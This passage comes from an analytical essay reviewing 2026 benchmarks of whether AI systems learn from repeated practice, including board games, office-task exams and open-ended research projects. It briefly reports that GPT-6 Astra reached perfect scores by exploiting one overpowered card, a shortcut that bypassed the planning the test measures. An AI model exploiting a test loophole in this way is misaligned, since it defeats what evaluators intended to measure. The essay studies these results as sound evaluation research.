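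Keeping notes can make a system perform worse. In the poker task, a model plays 120 hands against opponents with fixed habits, such as never folding. The opponent changes four times without warning, so notes on how to beat one opponent can hurt the model's play against the next. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (a standard forced bet) with no memory, but only 115 with a notepad.

Systems also overreacted to recent results. In the sales task, a model that assessed its New York sales forecasts as too high submitted a flat five-year forecast for king-size beds. A year later it assessed its forecasts as too low and predicted growth of about 16% a year for the same bed. In the disease task, which releases a series of studies with different measurements, a model had relevant evidence from earlier studies but treated 28 of the 36 patient groups as not applicable to the current study and gave them all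 the same estimate.

### Twenty games with invented rules

A system that improves at querying a database may be drawing on what it already knew about databases. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using 20 text games with invented rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps a player win promotion, while working hard does not. The player knows the goal and the available actions but has to discover the rules from the results.

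Li and colleagues gave 11 models five attempts at each of 15 games and ten attempts at each of five harder ones, and repeated the whole procedure three times. All the models used OpenCode, an open-source harness. The harder games count for half of the overall score. The table shows each model's average score over all its attempts, and its improvement, meaning the average of its last attempts minus the average of its first. (The first and last two count in a five-attempt game, and the first and last three in a ten-attempt game.)

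| Model | Mean score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.2 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.1 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 39.9 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38.2 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.6 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 22.3 | 9.2 |

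Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest and Qwen 3.8 Max improved most, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that performance and learning differ. They do, but mostly they go together. A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. The squared differences between each model's two ranks add up to 40, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 40) / (11 × (11² − 1)) = 0.82

This correlation is partly due to overlap, because the mean score includes the later attempts, which are higher for a model that improved. If scores rose steadily, a model's early average was roughly its mean minus half its improvement, which gives 49.5 for Opus 5.5 (61.0 − 11.5) and 38.5 for Qwen. Ranking the models by this estimate lowers the correlation only to about 0.76, so the overlap doesn't seem to explain much of it. But with only 11 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to above 0.9. The early scores also reflect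 some learning, since a model can discover a rule halfway through its first game.

The improvement column compares late attempts with early ones, so it needs a control for anything else that changes between them. Li and colleagues provide one by testing some models with no memory of earlier attempts. Without memory, Kimi K3 improved by 0.3 points, compared with 16.9 when it had a full record of its earlier games. Opus 5 got worse by 5.1 points without memory and improved by 11.4 with the record. Relative to the control, the record therefore added about the same amount to both models' improvement, 16.6 points for Kimi K3 and 16.5 for Opus 5.

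Lack of memory can't make a model get worse between attempts, so the drop of 5.1 points must come from luck or from differences between versions of a game. Qwen's lead of 1.4 points over Astra is smaller than that drop and may have the same causes. The control also used a simpler harness than OpenCode, so it can't show how much of each model's improvement in the table depended on memory.

To isolate learning, a control has to differ from the main run only in experience. One of the memory methods in the study, EvoTest, rewrites the model's instructions after each game and writes a small program to track the state of play. Kimi K3 averaged 48.0 with EvoTest and 31.9 without memory, but with EvoTest it improved by only 1.8 points between early and late attempts. Some of the 16-point difference probably came from a better way of playing that helped from the start. Subtracting the no-memory score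 would count all of it as learning.

The harness mattered too, though less than the choice of model. Moving Opus 5 from OpenCode to Claude Code raised its mean score from 53.8 to 62.3 and its improvement from 21.3 to 27.1, which would put it first in both columns of the table. GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement rose from 14.5 to 22.2 when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

### Students and changed surroundings

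Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game. Li and colleagues report that the best human players reached higher peaks than the models, with an average best score of 84.3, compared with 80.1 for Opus 5.5. But they chose the best student for each game after seeing the results, and averaged each model's peaks over all its trials. The top five students on each game averaged 75.1, below Opus 5.5.

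The students varied their play more between attempts than the AI systems did. After a disappointing game, they set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the AI systems. The systems tended to settle for a strategy that partly worked. In one run of a game about making gems, Opus 5 concluded after several failures that the more valuable gems were impossible to make, and kept making less valuable ones.

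Knowing the rules did not always prevent mistakes. In a game about a haunted inn, Opus 5 correctly listed which guests could not stay in which rooms, but then assigned rooms one guest at a time and left a later guest without a safe room. On its next attempt, it reserved rooms for the guests who needed them.

In half of the games, the characters or layout change between attempts but the rules stay the same. Li and colleagues compared how fast scores rose in these games and in games where the same version repeated. Sonnet 5 gained 4.90 points per attempt when nothing changed and 2.23 when the characters or layout did. Opus 5's gain fell from 4.10 to 3.51. Some of the apparent learning in the fixed games must therefore have been memory for particular answers, such as which position on a menu held the right dish. The drop was much smaller for some models than for others, and Qwen did slightly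 better when the surroundings changed.

### A board game played thirty times

In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reported its first results from a longer game and found no learning. The game, Earthborne Rangers, is played with cards and is about exploring a wilderness. Epoch chose it because it is obscure and needs little spatial reasoning. The part Epoch used takes a person two to four hours and has 21 objectives.

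Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played the same game 30 times in a row. They could take notes, and they knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that an experienced player had reached. Recent models did better than those of a year earlier only because they started with more accumulated skill, not because they learned more from repeated play.

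Epoch's records suggest why. Each time a player takes "fatigue", cards leave the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and so gets about 15 rounds a day. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 took 2.1 per round, got fewer than 8 rounds, and did not learn to avoid fatigue. They also experimented very little. Players can choose among 32 broad types of deck, and the best may allow twice the score of the worst, but some models used the same type in every practice game.

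Bad notes were only part of the problem. When Epoch gave the models an experienced player's advice, they achieved just 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

These first results came from only one to three runs per model, and Epoch warned that a better set-up might produce higher scores. During a long game, the harness regularly replaces the model's history with a summary to free up space. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that making these summaries more often did raise GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or almost three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the same change. An outside auditor praised the game as a test but concluded that the set-up probably hid some of the models' ability to learn. The auditor also found that the models' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant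 anecdotes.

At the end of July, Epoch added a proper control, which compares a model that plays ten games with one that plays only two and is told that both count. Each run is scored by the better of its last two games, so the longer run gets no extra chances at a lucky score. At first, the ten-game runs scored about the same as the two-game runs or worse.

GPT-6 Astra then scored much higher. According to the summary of an October update on Epoch AI's staff profile of Benjamin Ou, Astra scored perfectly in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Earlier models had used the card without making full use of it, and the best human player had found the same trick. Epoch banned the card because it let players skip much of the planning the test is meant to measure.

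Discovering a trick like this through play would be learning, and researchers value people who find such shortcuts. But Astra could also have found it in the card list before its first game. Astra could get a perfect score either way, and the two-game control would show only whether it needed more than two games to find the trick.

By October some learning was visible. In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models achieved two or three more. Luck may have inflated the five-objective gain, since it is the best result from several models and settings, and Epoch now uses only five runs per model in its larger experiments. Still, these gains are hard to reconcile with July's conclusion that AI doesn't improve with practice.

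### Five assignments in a row

The *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests office work instead of games. Each of its 120 tasks has five linked assignments, or levels, written by professionals. In one task, an engineer's team uses an old version of a computer chip design. The system first lists the bug fixes that version lacks, then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks their security and writes a notice for customers. The system must pass each level to reach the next, and it keeps its notes from one task to another.

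The best of the 17 systems, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 286 of the 600 levels (47.7%) and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. Levels it never reached count as failures in that percentage. It passed 76% of the 378 levels it attempted.

The benchmark's main measure of improvement compares two trials. In one, a system submits its work once per level. In the other, a system that fails is told which category of requirements it missed and may revise its work and submit again. The median system completed 5.3 percentage points more of the benchmark in the trial that allowed revision.

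That gain could come entirely from having a second try. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of passing each level, regardless of its earlier attempts. It will complete 27.7% of levels on average, because every failure ends the task. If a second submission turns one in eight failures into a pass, the chance of passing a level rises to 65% and average completion rises to 32.8%, an increase of 5.2 points. Correcting a failed submission shows that the system can respond to feedback, but a later task is needed to test whether it retained what it learned.

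The low scores on later levels are equally hard to interpret. In the trial with feedback, the median pass rate was 62.5% at the first level, but systems passed all five levels in only 8.3% of tasks. A system with a constant 62.5% chance of passing each level would complete 0.625⁵, or 9.5%, of its tasks. So the steep fall is close to what we would see if systems neither learned nor forgot anything. It might also hide some learning, since the later levels have more requirements.

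The paper acknowledges that its two trials test feedback and revision together. It proposes a run that resets the harness before every task, with everything else kept the same, to isolate what a system retained. Until someone does that run, the exam mainly measures how well systems carry out long professional assignments.

### Why gains are hard to measure

Gains from experience are hard to compare when a system already scores near the maximum, because it has little room to improve. Dividing the gain by the remaining room helps, but it also magnifies small errors near the top. If a system scores 0.97 out of 1 with experience and 0.95 without, its normalized gain is 40%. If its score without experience had been 0.96, the normalized gain would have been 25%.

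Prior knowledge can make a model appear to learn more slowly or more quickly than it does. A model that can already give the answer has little room to improve, while one that needs only a hint to retrieve it improves quickly. The software task in *Continual Learning Bench* uses real bugs from two public projects, so the fixes may have been in the models' training data. Four of the 12 systems did worse on this task with experience than without. Tests with invented rules reduce this problem, although a model may have trained on similar rules, as with the ARC games.

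Noise is the most serious difficulty when ranking systems. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation between systems that reflects real differences. If scores with and without experience vary by the same amount, the reliability of the difference between them is

R_gain = [ (R_with + R_without) / 2 − c ] / (1 − c)

where c is the correlation between the two scores. If both scores have a reliability of 0.9 and they correlate at 0.8, the gain has a reliability of (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), or 0.5. Half of the variation in measured gains is then noise, although each score is 90% reliable. This happens because strong systems score well under both conditions. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of the real differences between systems but keeps the errors from both.

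Averaging four runs under each condition cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the reliability of the gain to 0.8. Reliability can be low even when every system has learned. If every system gained exactly 10 points, for example, all of them would have improved, but an examiner couldn't rank them by gain.

Some published margins of error for the gain from experience leave out the noise in the score without it. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times with its experience but only once without, and they gave the gain the same margin as the score with experience. The omitted noise can be large. GPT-5.4 played poker without memory once for each of four memory systems, and its winnings in those runs ranged from 81 to 142 big blinds. With a full history it won 96, which counts as a loss of 38 because it happened to win 134 in the comparison run. With a notepad it won 81, the same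 as in its comparison run, so its gain was zero. Ranking by gain therefore puts the notepad ahead of the full history, although the model won more with the full history.

The exam's automated grader adds noise to the results. It agrees with people on 96.9% of individual requirements, but a level has about 27 requirements and a system must meet all of them to pass. If disagreements were independent, a typical level would contain at least one about 58% of the time. They probably cluster in difficult cases, and many would not change the verdict, but some levels will pass or fail by mistake. One system even completed less of the benchmark when it had a second try at every level (10.0% instead of 11.3%).

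### Where the results disagree

Results are mixed on whether systems should keep a complete record or distil it into lessons. A complete record beat the notepad in *Continual Learning Bench*, and in *Learn2Play Bench* it was the best of the tested memory methods for Kimi K3. But for Opus 5, EvoTest and a method that writes reflections after each game both had slightly higher mean scores than the complete record. One risk of distilling is that a system can record a guess as a rule. In one EvoTest run of the gem game, the system responded to a single failed recipe by writing an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. A system with the original record could have rechecked it and found how weak the evidence was.

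A complete record also has to fit in the input. The record of a few short games does, but a single game of Earthborne Rangers is long enough to require several rounds of summarizing, so a system has to take good notes to retain what it learns. Newer models seem to be better at this. ARC Prize says that Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 were unusually precise and compact, and Epoch has observed that as models improve, their notes get better and their gains get larger. Keeping everything may have worked better partly because earlier models were bad at choosing what to keep.

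It is also unclear whether systems with more skill learn more. The correlation in *Learn2Play Bench* suggests that they do, and the same calculation for the 12 systems in *Continual Learning Bench* gives 0.83, though the two measures overlap there too. But in *Continual Learning Bench*, Sonnet 4.6 gained more than Opus 4.7, Anthropic's larger model. EvaLearn, a 2025 test in which models solved sequences of related problems, found that models with higher scores on separate problems had no consistent advantage in learning, and that some did worse with experience. Its models are much older than those in the games of October 2026, so the relationship may have changed.

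The best-controlled results show that current systems learn from experience without any change to their weights. In *Continual Learning Bench*, the best system captured about a quarter of the improvement available to it. If 100 is taken as the top score in *Learn2Play Bench*, the normalized gain from having a full record was 24% for Kimi K3 and 18% for Opus 5. The similarity between the two benchmarks' results may be a coincidence, since the games and the office tasks differ so much. It may also be impossible for anyone to learn to reach the highest score in so few attempts.

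The tests provide the least evidence about how long learning continues. Epoch tried runs of 18 games instead of ten, but dropped them because the extra practice had little effect. If that holds for other kinds of work, current systems learn most of what they will learn in the first few attempts. People may need dozens of games to master Earthborne Rangers, and they keep improving for most of them.

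## Which measure better predicts research capability

A research project can last for months, much longer than any of these tests of repeated practice, so it is unclear whether a large gain over ten games predicts good research better than a high score on a snapshot test does. Most of the evidence on predicting research success is about people, and it applies to AI models only if the conditions behind it hold for them too.

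### What the human evidence depends on

An ability test can forecast a scientist's career partly because the candidates have had similar schooling, most of their research training is still to come, and the person tested is the one who will learn and later write the papers.

AI models differ in how much training they have had, so a higher score may only reflect more training. If a developer trained two models on identical data, the higher scorer would have learned more from it. But that comparison would measure how well each model learned while its weights were changing, which may differ from how well it learns during a project, when its weights are fixed.

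A model is also tested when its training is mostly over, so its score is more useful as a sample of its work than as a forecast of its growth. A laboratory choosing a model for next month's experiments is in a similar position to a university hiring a professor, which reads her papers and doesn't ask for her GRE score.

The learner changes too, because the next release is usually a different model. The old model can leave notes for the new one, but *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* compares this to students who each try the saxophone once, write down what went wrong and hand their notes to another beginner. Patel adds that products that do update their weights during use learn the same thing from everybody. The programming tool Cursor, for example, has a model that uses more than 400 million requests a day to learn which suggested edits people accept. A single research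 project produces far too little data for that kind of training.

So the human studies can't show which measure works better for models. Someone has to look at models doing research.

### Stored skill and learning within a project

Much of research resembles work that people have done many times before. Writing code for an experiment, choosing a statistical test and knowing the literature call mostly for accumulated skill. Interpreting a surprising result requires learning, because nobody yet knows what it means. So do working in a codebase that a research group wrote for its own use and revising a hypothesis several times over six months.

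Many tasks require both learning efficiency and accumulated skill. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren et al., 2026) collects 75 tasks from researchers' unfinished projects. Each starts with a real request, such as repairing a script or adding a table to a paper. The AI system receives the project's files as they were when the request was made, including outdated drafts and failed attempts, along with a summary of earlier decisions that still apply. It passes only if its work meets every item on a checklist.

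In one task, a training program had stopped working, and two repairs both got it running again. One passed all 20 checks. The other passed 16, because it had changed parts of the method that a reference paper in the project's files required. General programming skill was enough to get the program running, but preserving the method meant learning it from the files.

Three of the seven models passed about 69% of tasks when the checklist covered only the requested output and general good practice. When it also covered earlier decisions and the project's files, their pass rates fell to 40.0%, 31.6% and 28.4%. Some drop was inevitable because a longer checklist gives a system more ways to fail, but the gap between the highest and lowest of the three also grew, from 0.4 points to 11.6. This suggests that models with similar general skill can differ in how well they learn from a project's history.

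The rankings also depended on the stage of research. Kimi K3 came third in coding but last in writing, so a coding test would have been a poor guide to its usefulness as a co-author. Designing studies and running experiments were among the three hardest stages for every model. Each model gets a summary of earlier decisions, so the tasks don't test whether it would have remembered them over months of work.

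### Scores that rise with time

An examiner can look for learning by scoring a system repeatedly while it works on one problem. RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, compared human experts with AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task on their own) on seven machine-learning engineering problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours and about twice as high with 32.

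The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, so the last comparison is between the best of several experts' attempts and the best of many agent runs. It does not show how much one person learns in 32 hours. The agents were also far weaker than today's agents.

In its July review of ways to measure capability, METR (2026) still assumes that agents' scores level off sooner than people's on most tasks. One measure it describes is the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person who spends the same amount. Suppose an agent scores 40 after spending $100, 50 after $1,000 and 52 after $10,000, while a person scores 10, 45 and 70 at the same budgets. The agent's horizon is between $1,000 and $10,000. A test that stopped at $1,000 would rank the agent higher, although the person would do better on a $10,000 project.

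Model rankings can change with time in the same way. Bespoke Labs' *Introducing AutoResearchExam* reports that on its open-ended machine-learning problems, Astra started strongly and led until Fable, an Anthropic model, overtook it near the end. Limiting how much text a model may process can also distort the results. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that longer tasks need more text, so models reach a fixed limit on those tasks first.

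The largest study of this kind is *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance. It has 134 tasks in six areas, including science, software, law and mathematical proof, and agents work on each task for at least 12 hours. The agents can test their work themselves or submit it to a hidden judge, which returns a score or a diagnosis. Human experts took an average of 57 hours on the tasks for which the researchers recorded their time.

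Averaged over all the tasks, each model's scores closely followed a log-sigmoid curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the best score so far after t hours, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of S_max, and β sets how steep the rise is. If S_max is 60, t_mid is one hour and β is 1, the score is 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and 55 after twelve. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the scores for the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point.

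The curve explained 99.8% of the variation in the average scores. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a summary of the study, explains that a best-so-far score can never fall and that each average combines 402 runs, which makes the close fit less remarkable. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for this curve.

### Learning or continued search

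A rising curve might show only that an agent kept trying. Imagine an agent that learns nothing and makes one fresh attempt after another. On a given task it succeeds at a constant rate of λ per hour, so the chance that it is still failing after t hours is e^(−λt). Some tasks are harder than others. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the average share of tasks solved by time t is

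1 − 1/(1 + mt) = 1 / (1 + (1/m)/t)

This is the log-sigmoid curve with β equal to 1, a ceiling of 100% and a halfway time of 1/m. An agent with no memory can therefore produce the same kind of curve as one that learns, so the curve's shape is not evidence of learning.

Zhu and colleagues have better evidence from a direct comparison. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a total of 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six two-hour attempts with everything deleted between attempts. The continuous runs scored 43.0 on average, compared with 36.1 for the best of the separate attempts. Experience added 6.9 points beyond what repeated attempts achieved.

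However, the continuous runs also kept their files. A half-finished program is useful even to an agent that has no record of writing it, and every fresh attempt had to spend part of its two hours getting started. The researchers could have measured the effect of keeping the files by adding runs in which the agent kept them but lost its notes and history.

Another experiment suggests that memory did matter. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4 to 6 points higher with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, although it could save files in both cases.

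Zhu and colleagues estimate that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. They picked 18 tasks on which models' first attempts scored similarly, about 7 out of 100 on average, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. The gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between the releases of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5. Newer models also improved their best score with a larger share of their submissions, so their larger gains didn't come only from submitting more often.

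But similar first scores do not guarantee similar priors. Two chemists might both fail at their first attempt to make a new compound, but the one who knows ten other methods will probably recover faster. Some of the increase in speed may therefore come from greater accumulated skill. The doubling also can't continue for long on these tasks, because a system that starts at 7 can gain at most 93 points.

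Thirty-nine of the 134 tasks involve science or machine learning. The table compares the five models' scores on these tasks after 12 hours with two measures from all 134 tasks: the score after two hours and the gain over the next ten.

| Model | All tasks, 2 hours | Gain from 2 to 12 hours | Science and machine learning, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 11.6 | 44.3 |
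| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 11.4 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 9.6 | 33.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 7.7 | 30.0 |

The gain ranks the models in the same order as their science scores, while the two-hour score reverses GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4. But the two-hour score correlates more strongly with the science scores, at 0.97 against 0.82. With only five models, neither result means much, and GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 are only 0.3 points apart in science. The columns also overlap, because the science tasks are part of the full set.

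Even the science tasks differ from research, because the agent gets feedback from a judge who already knows the answer, and a scientist working on a new problem does not. In one task, an agent running GPT-5.5 had to recreate the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves, published in 2016. It made 224 submissions, 27 of which noticeably improved its best score, and the score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. The biggest jump came after the judge's feedback showed that the motion of the source was the weakest part and the agent concentrated on that.

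### Agents that carried out whole projects

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) came closer to real research by taking five published papers and removing the new method from each. Agents got the data, the older methods and the scoring code, and had to invent a better method. An agent running GPT-5, which dates from 2025, beat the older methods in only one of 15 runs, but in that run it also beat the published method. On average, it stopped improving after about nine hours. The agent still had a fixed score to aim at.

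In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a fixed score. They gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers and asked people who had written those papers to grade the results as conference reviewers. One question was whether researchers could map and control a language model's personality by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is losing accuracy because the data have changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each project, plus computing time for experiments.

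The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Both agents gave up on their best ideas too early. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

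The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, which could have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These biases probably did not determine the verdicts, because automated reviewers raised many of the same objections. The small sample is a bigger limitation. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness had most of the same problems, although that agent used up its whole budget in just over two days.

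OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. However, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also still chose research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

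The company took these measurements itself, using an automated classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes. A day of agent work refers only to running time, so 3.1 days may accomplish less than a researcher does in one day. But a company has little reason to exaggerate how much help its agents need, so the figure for interventions is easier to believe than the claim about interns.

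OpenAI does not say what help people gave when they stepped in. If they mostly corrected faulty code, the agents lacked skill. If they mostly explained how the company's systems work, the agents had not learned things a new employee would pick up in a few weeks.

### Why the agents failed

A lack of engineering skill can't explain the two rejected papers. Before the experiments, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck on errors it could not fix, but this didn't happen.

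The agents' use of feedback looks more like a failure to learn. Their automated reviewer never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but didn't redesign the studies. They also stopped following instructions they had acknowledged at the start, and both papers exceeded the page limit. *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which an agent's accumulated history eventually overwhelms its ability to reason.

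A fault in the harness may have worsened the results. It forced the agent to restart 14 times in one project and five times in the other, each time with only its files and a short summary. But the project with fewer restarts failed in much the same way, and so did the repeat run in a different harness.

Kirgis and colleagues mainly blame the agents' poor judgement and lack of creative problem-solving, though some of the co-authors think the agents reasoned badly or became locked into their first conclusions. The reviews support the explanation about judgement, because they listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones and the agents treated them as about equally important. The instructions may also have contributed, since each agent had to produce a paper and could not report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

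Poor judgement doesn't clearly favour either measure. Researchers learn which objections are fatal by having their own work criticised over many years, so judgement is partly an accumulated skill. Developers may find judgement hard to train because so much of their training uses tasks that a program can score. But an agent that learned well during a project might have noticed by the fifth rejection that adding caveats wasn't working.

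Examiners could separate these explanations by telling the agent which flaw is fatal. If it then redesigns the study, it probably lacked only the judgement to see which criticism mattered. If it only adds another caveat, it can't make good use of even clear feedback. A second project with a similar flaw would show whether it had learned from the first.

### A study that could decide

Neither EdgeBench nor the study by Kirgis and colleagues measured systems' skill and learning in advance and then checked which better predicted their research performance. To do this, examiners would choose a range of AI systems and fix their versions. They would give each system snapshot tests of skill, measure its gain on unfamiliar tasks, and publish the scores before any research began. Every system would then work on the same unpublished questions for several weeks, and experts would grade the papers without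 knowing which system or person had written them.

The questions would have to be unpublished and of a new kind, because the study would favour the measure of skill if they resembled problems in the training data. The examiners would also have to count every attempt, since a developer could submit 20 papers and report only the one that was accepted.

Grading would add a lot of noise. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reviewed the same papers. About half of the variation in scores was subjective, which implies a reliability of about 0.5. Averaging the scores of four independent panels would raise the reliability to 0.8.

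The main result would be how much each measure adds to the other. If skill correlates with research quality at r₁, gain correlates with it at r₂, and the two measures correlate with each other at c, then together they account for this share of the variation:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·c) / (1 − c²)

Suppose skill correlates with research quality at 0.7 (r₁) and gain correlates with it at 0.6 (r₂). Skill alone then accounts for 49% of the variation in research quality. If skill and gain correlate at 0.8, adding the gain leaves the total at 49%, so measuring it would waste money. If they correlate at only 0.4, the total rises to 61%. A study that reported only the 0.6 correlation would leave out the most important figure, which is how much the gain adds to a prediction based on skill.

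The examiners would also need to measure gains as reliably as skill. Suppose the true correlation with research quality is 0.8 for gain and 0.6 for skill, but the measure of gain has a reliability of 0.5 and the measure of skill has a reliability of 0.9. Measurement error multiplies each correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability, so both observed correlations would be about 0.57, and gain would look no better than skill as a predictor.

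Testing enough systems may be the hardest problem. With 20 systems, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Systems from the same developer also tend to resemble one another, which makes the estimate less certain. At $3,000 a project, testing 20 systems on ten questions each would cost $600,000 in model use, before paying reviewers.

Comparing each system with itself would require fewer systems. Examiners could run the same model on the same questions twice, once with its memory intact and once with its notes and history deleted every night but its files kept. If the papers were equally good, learning during the project would hardly matter, and a snapshot test would probably be enough. If the papers were much worse without memory, and the systems with the largest measured gains lost the most, this would be good evidence that gains predict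 research capability. The answer could well depend on the length of the project, so the examiners should include projects lasting from a week to several months.
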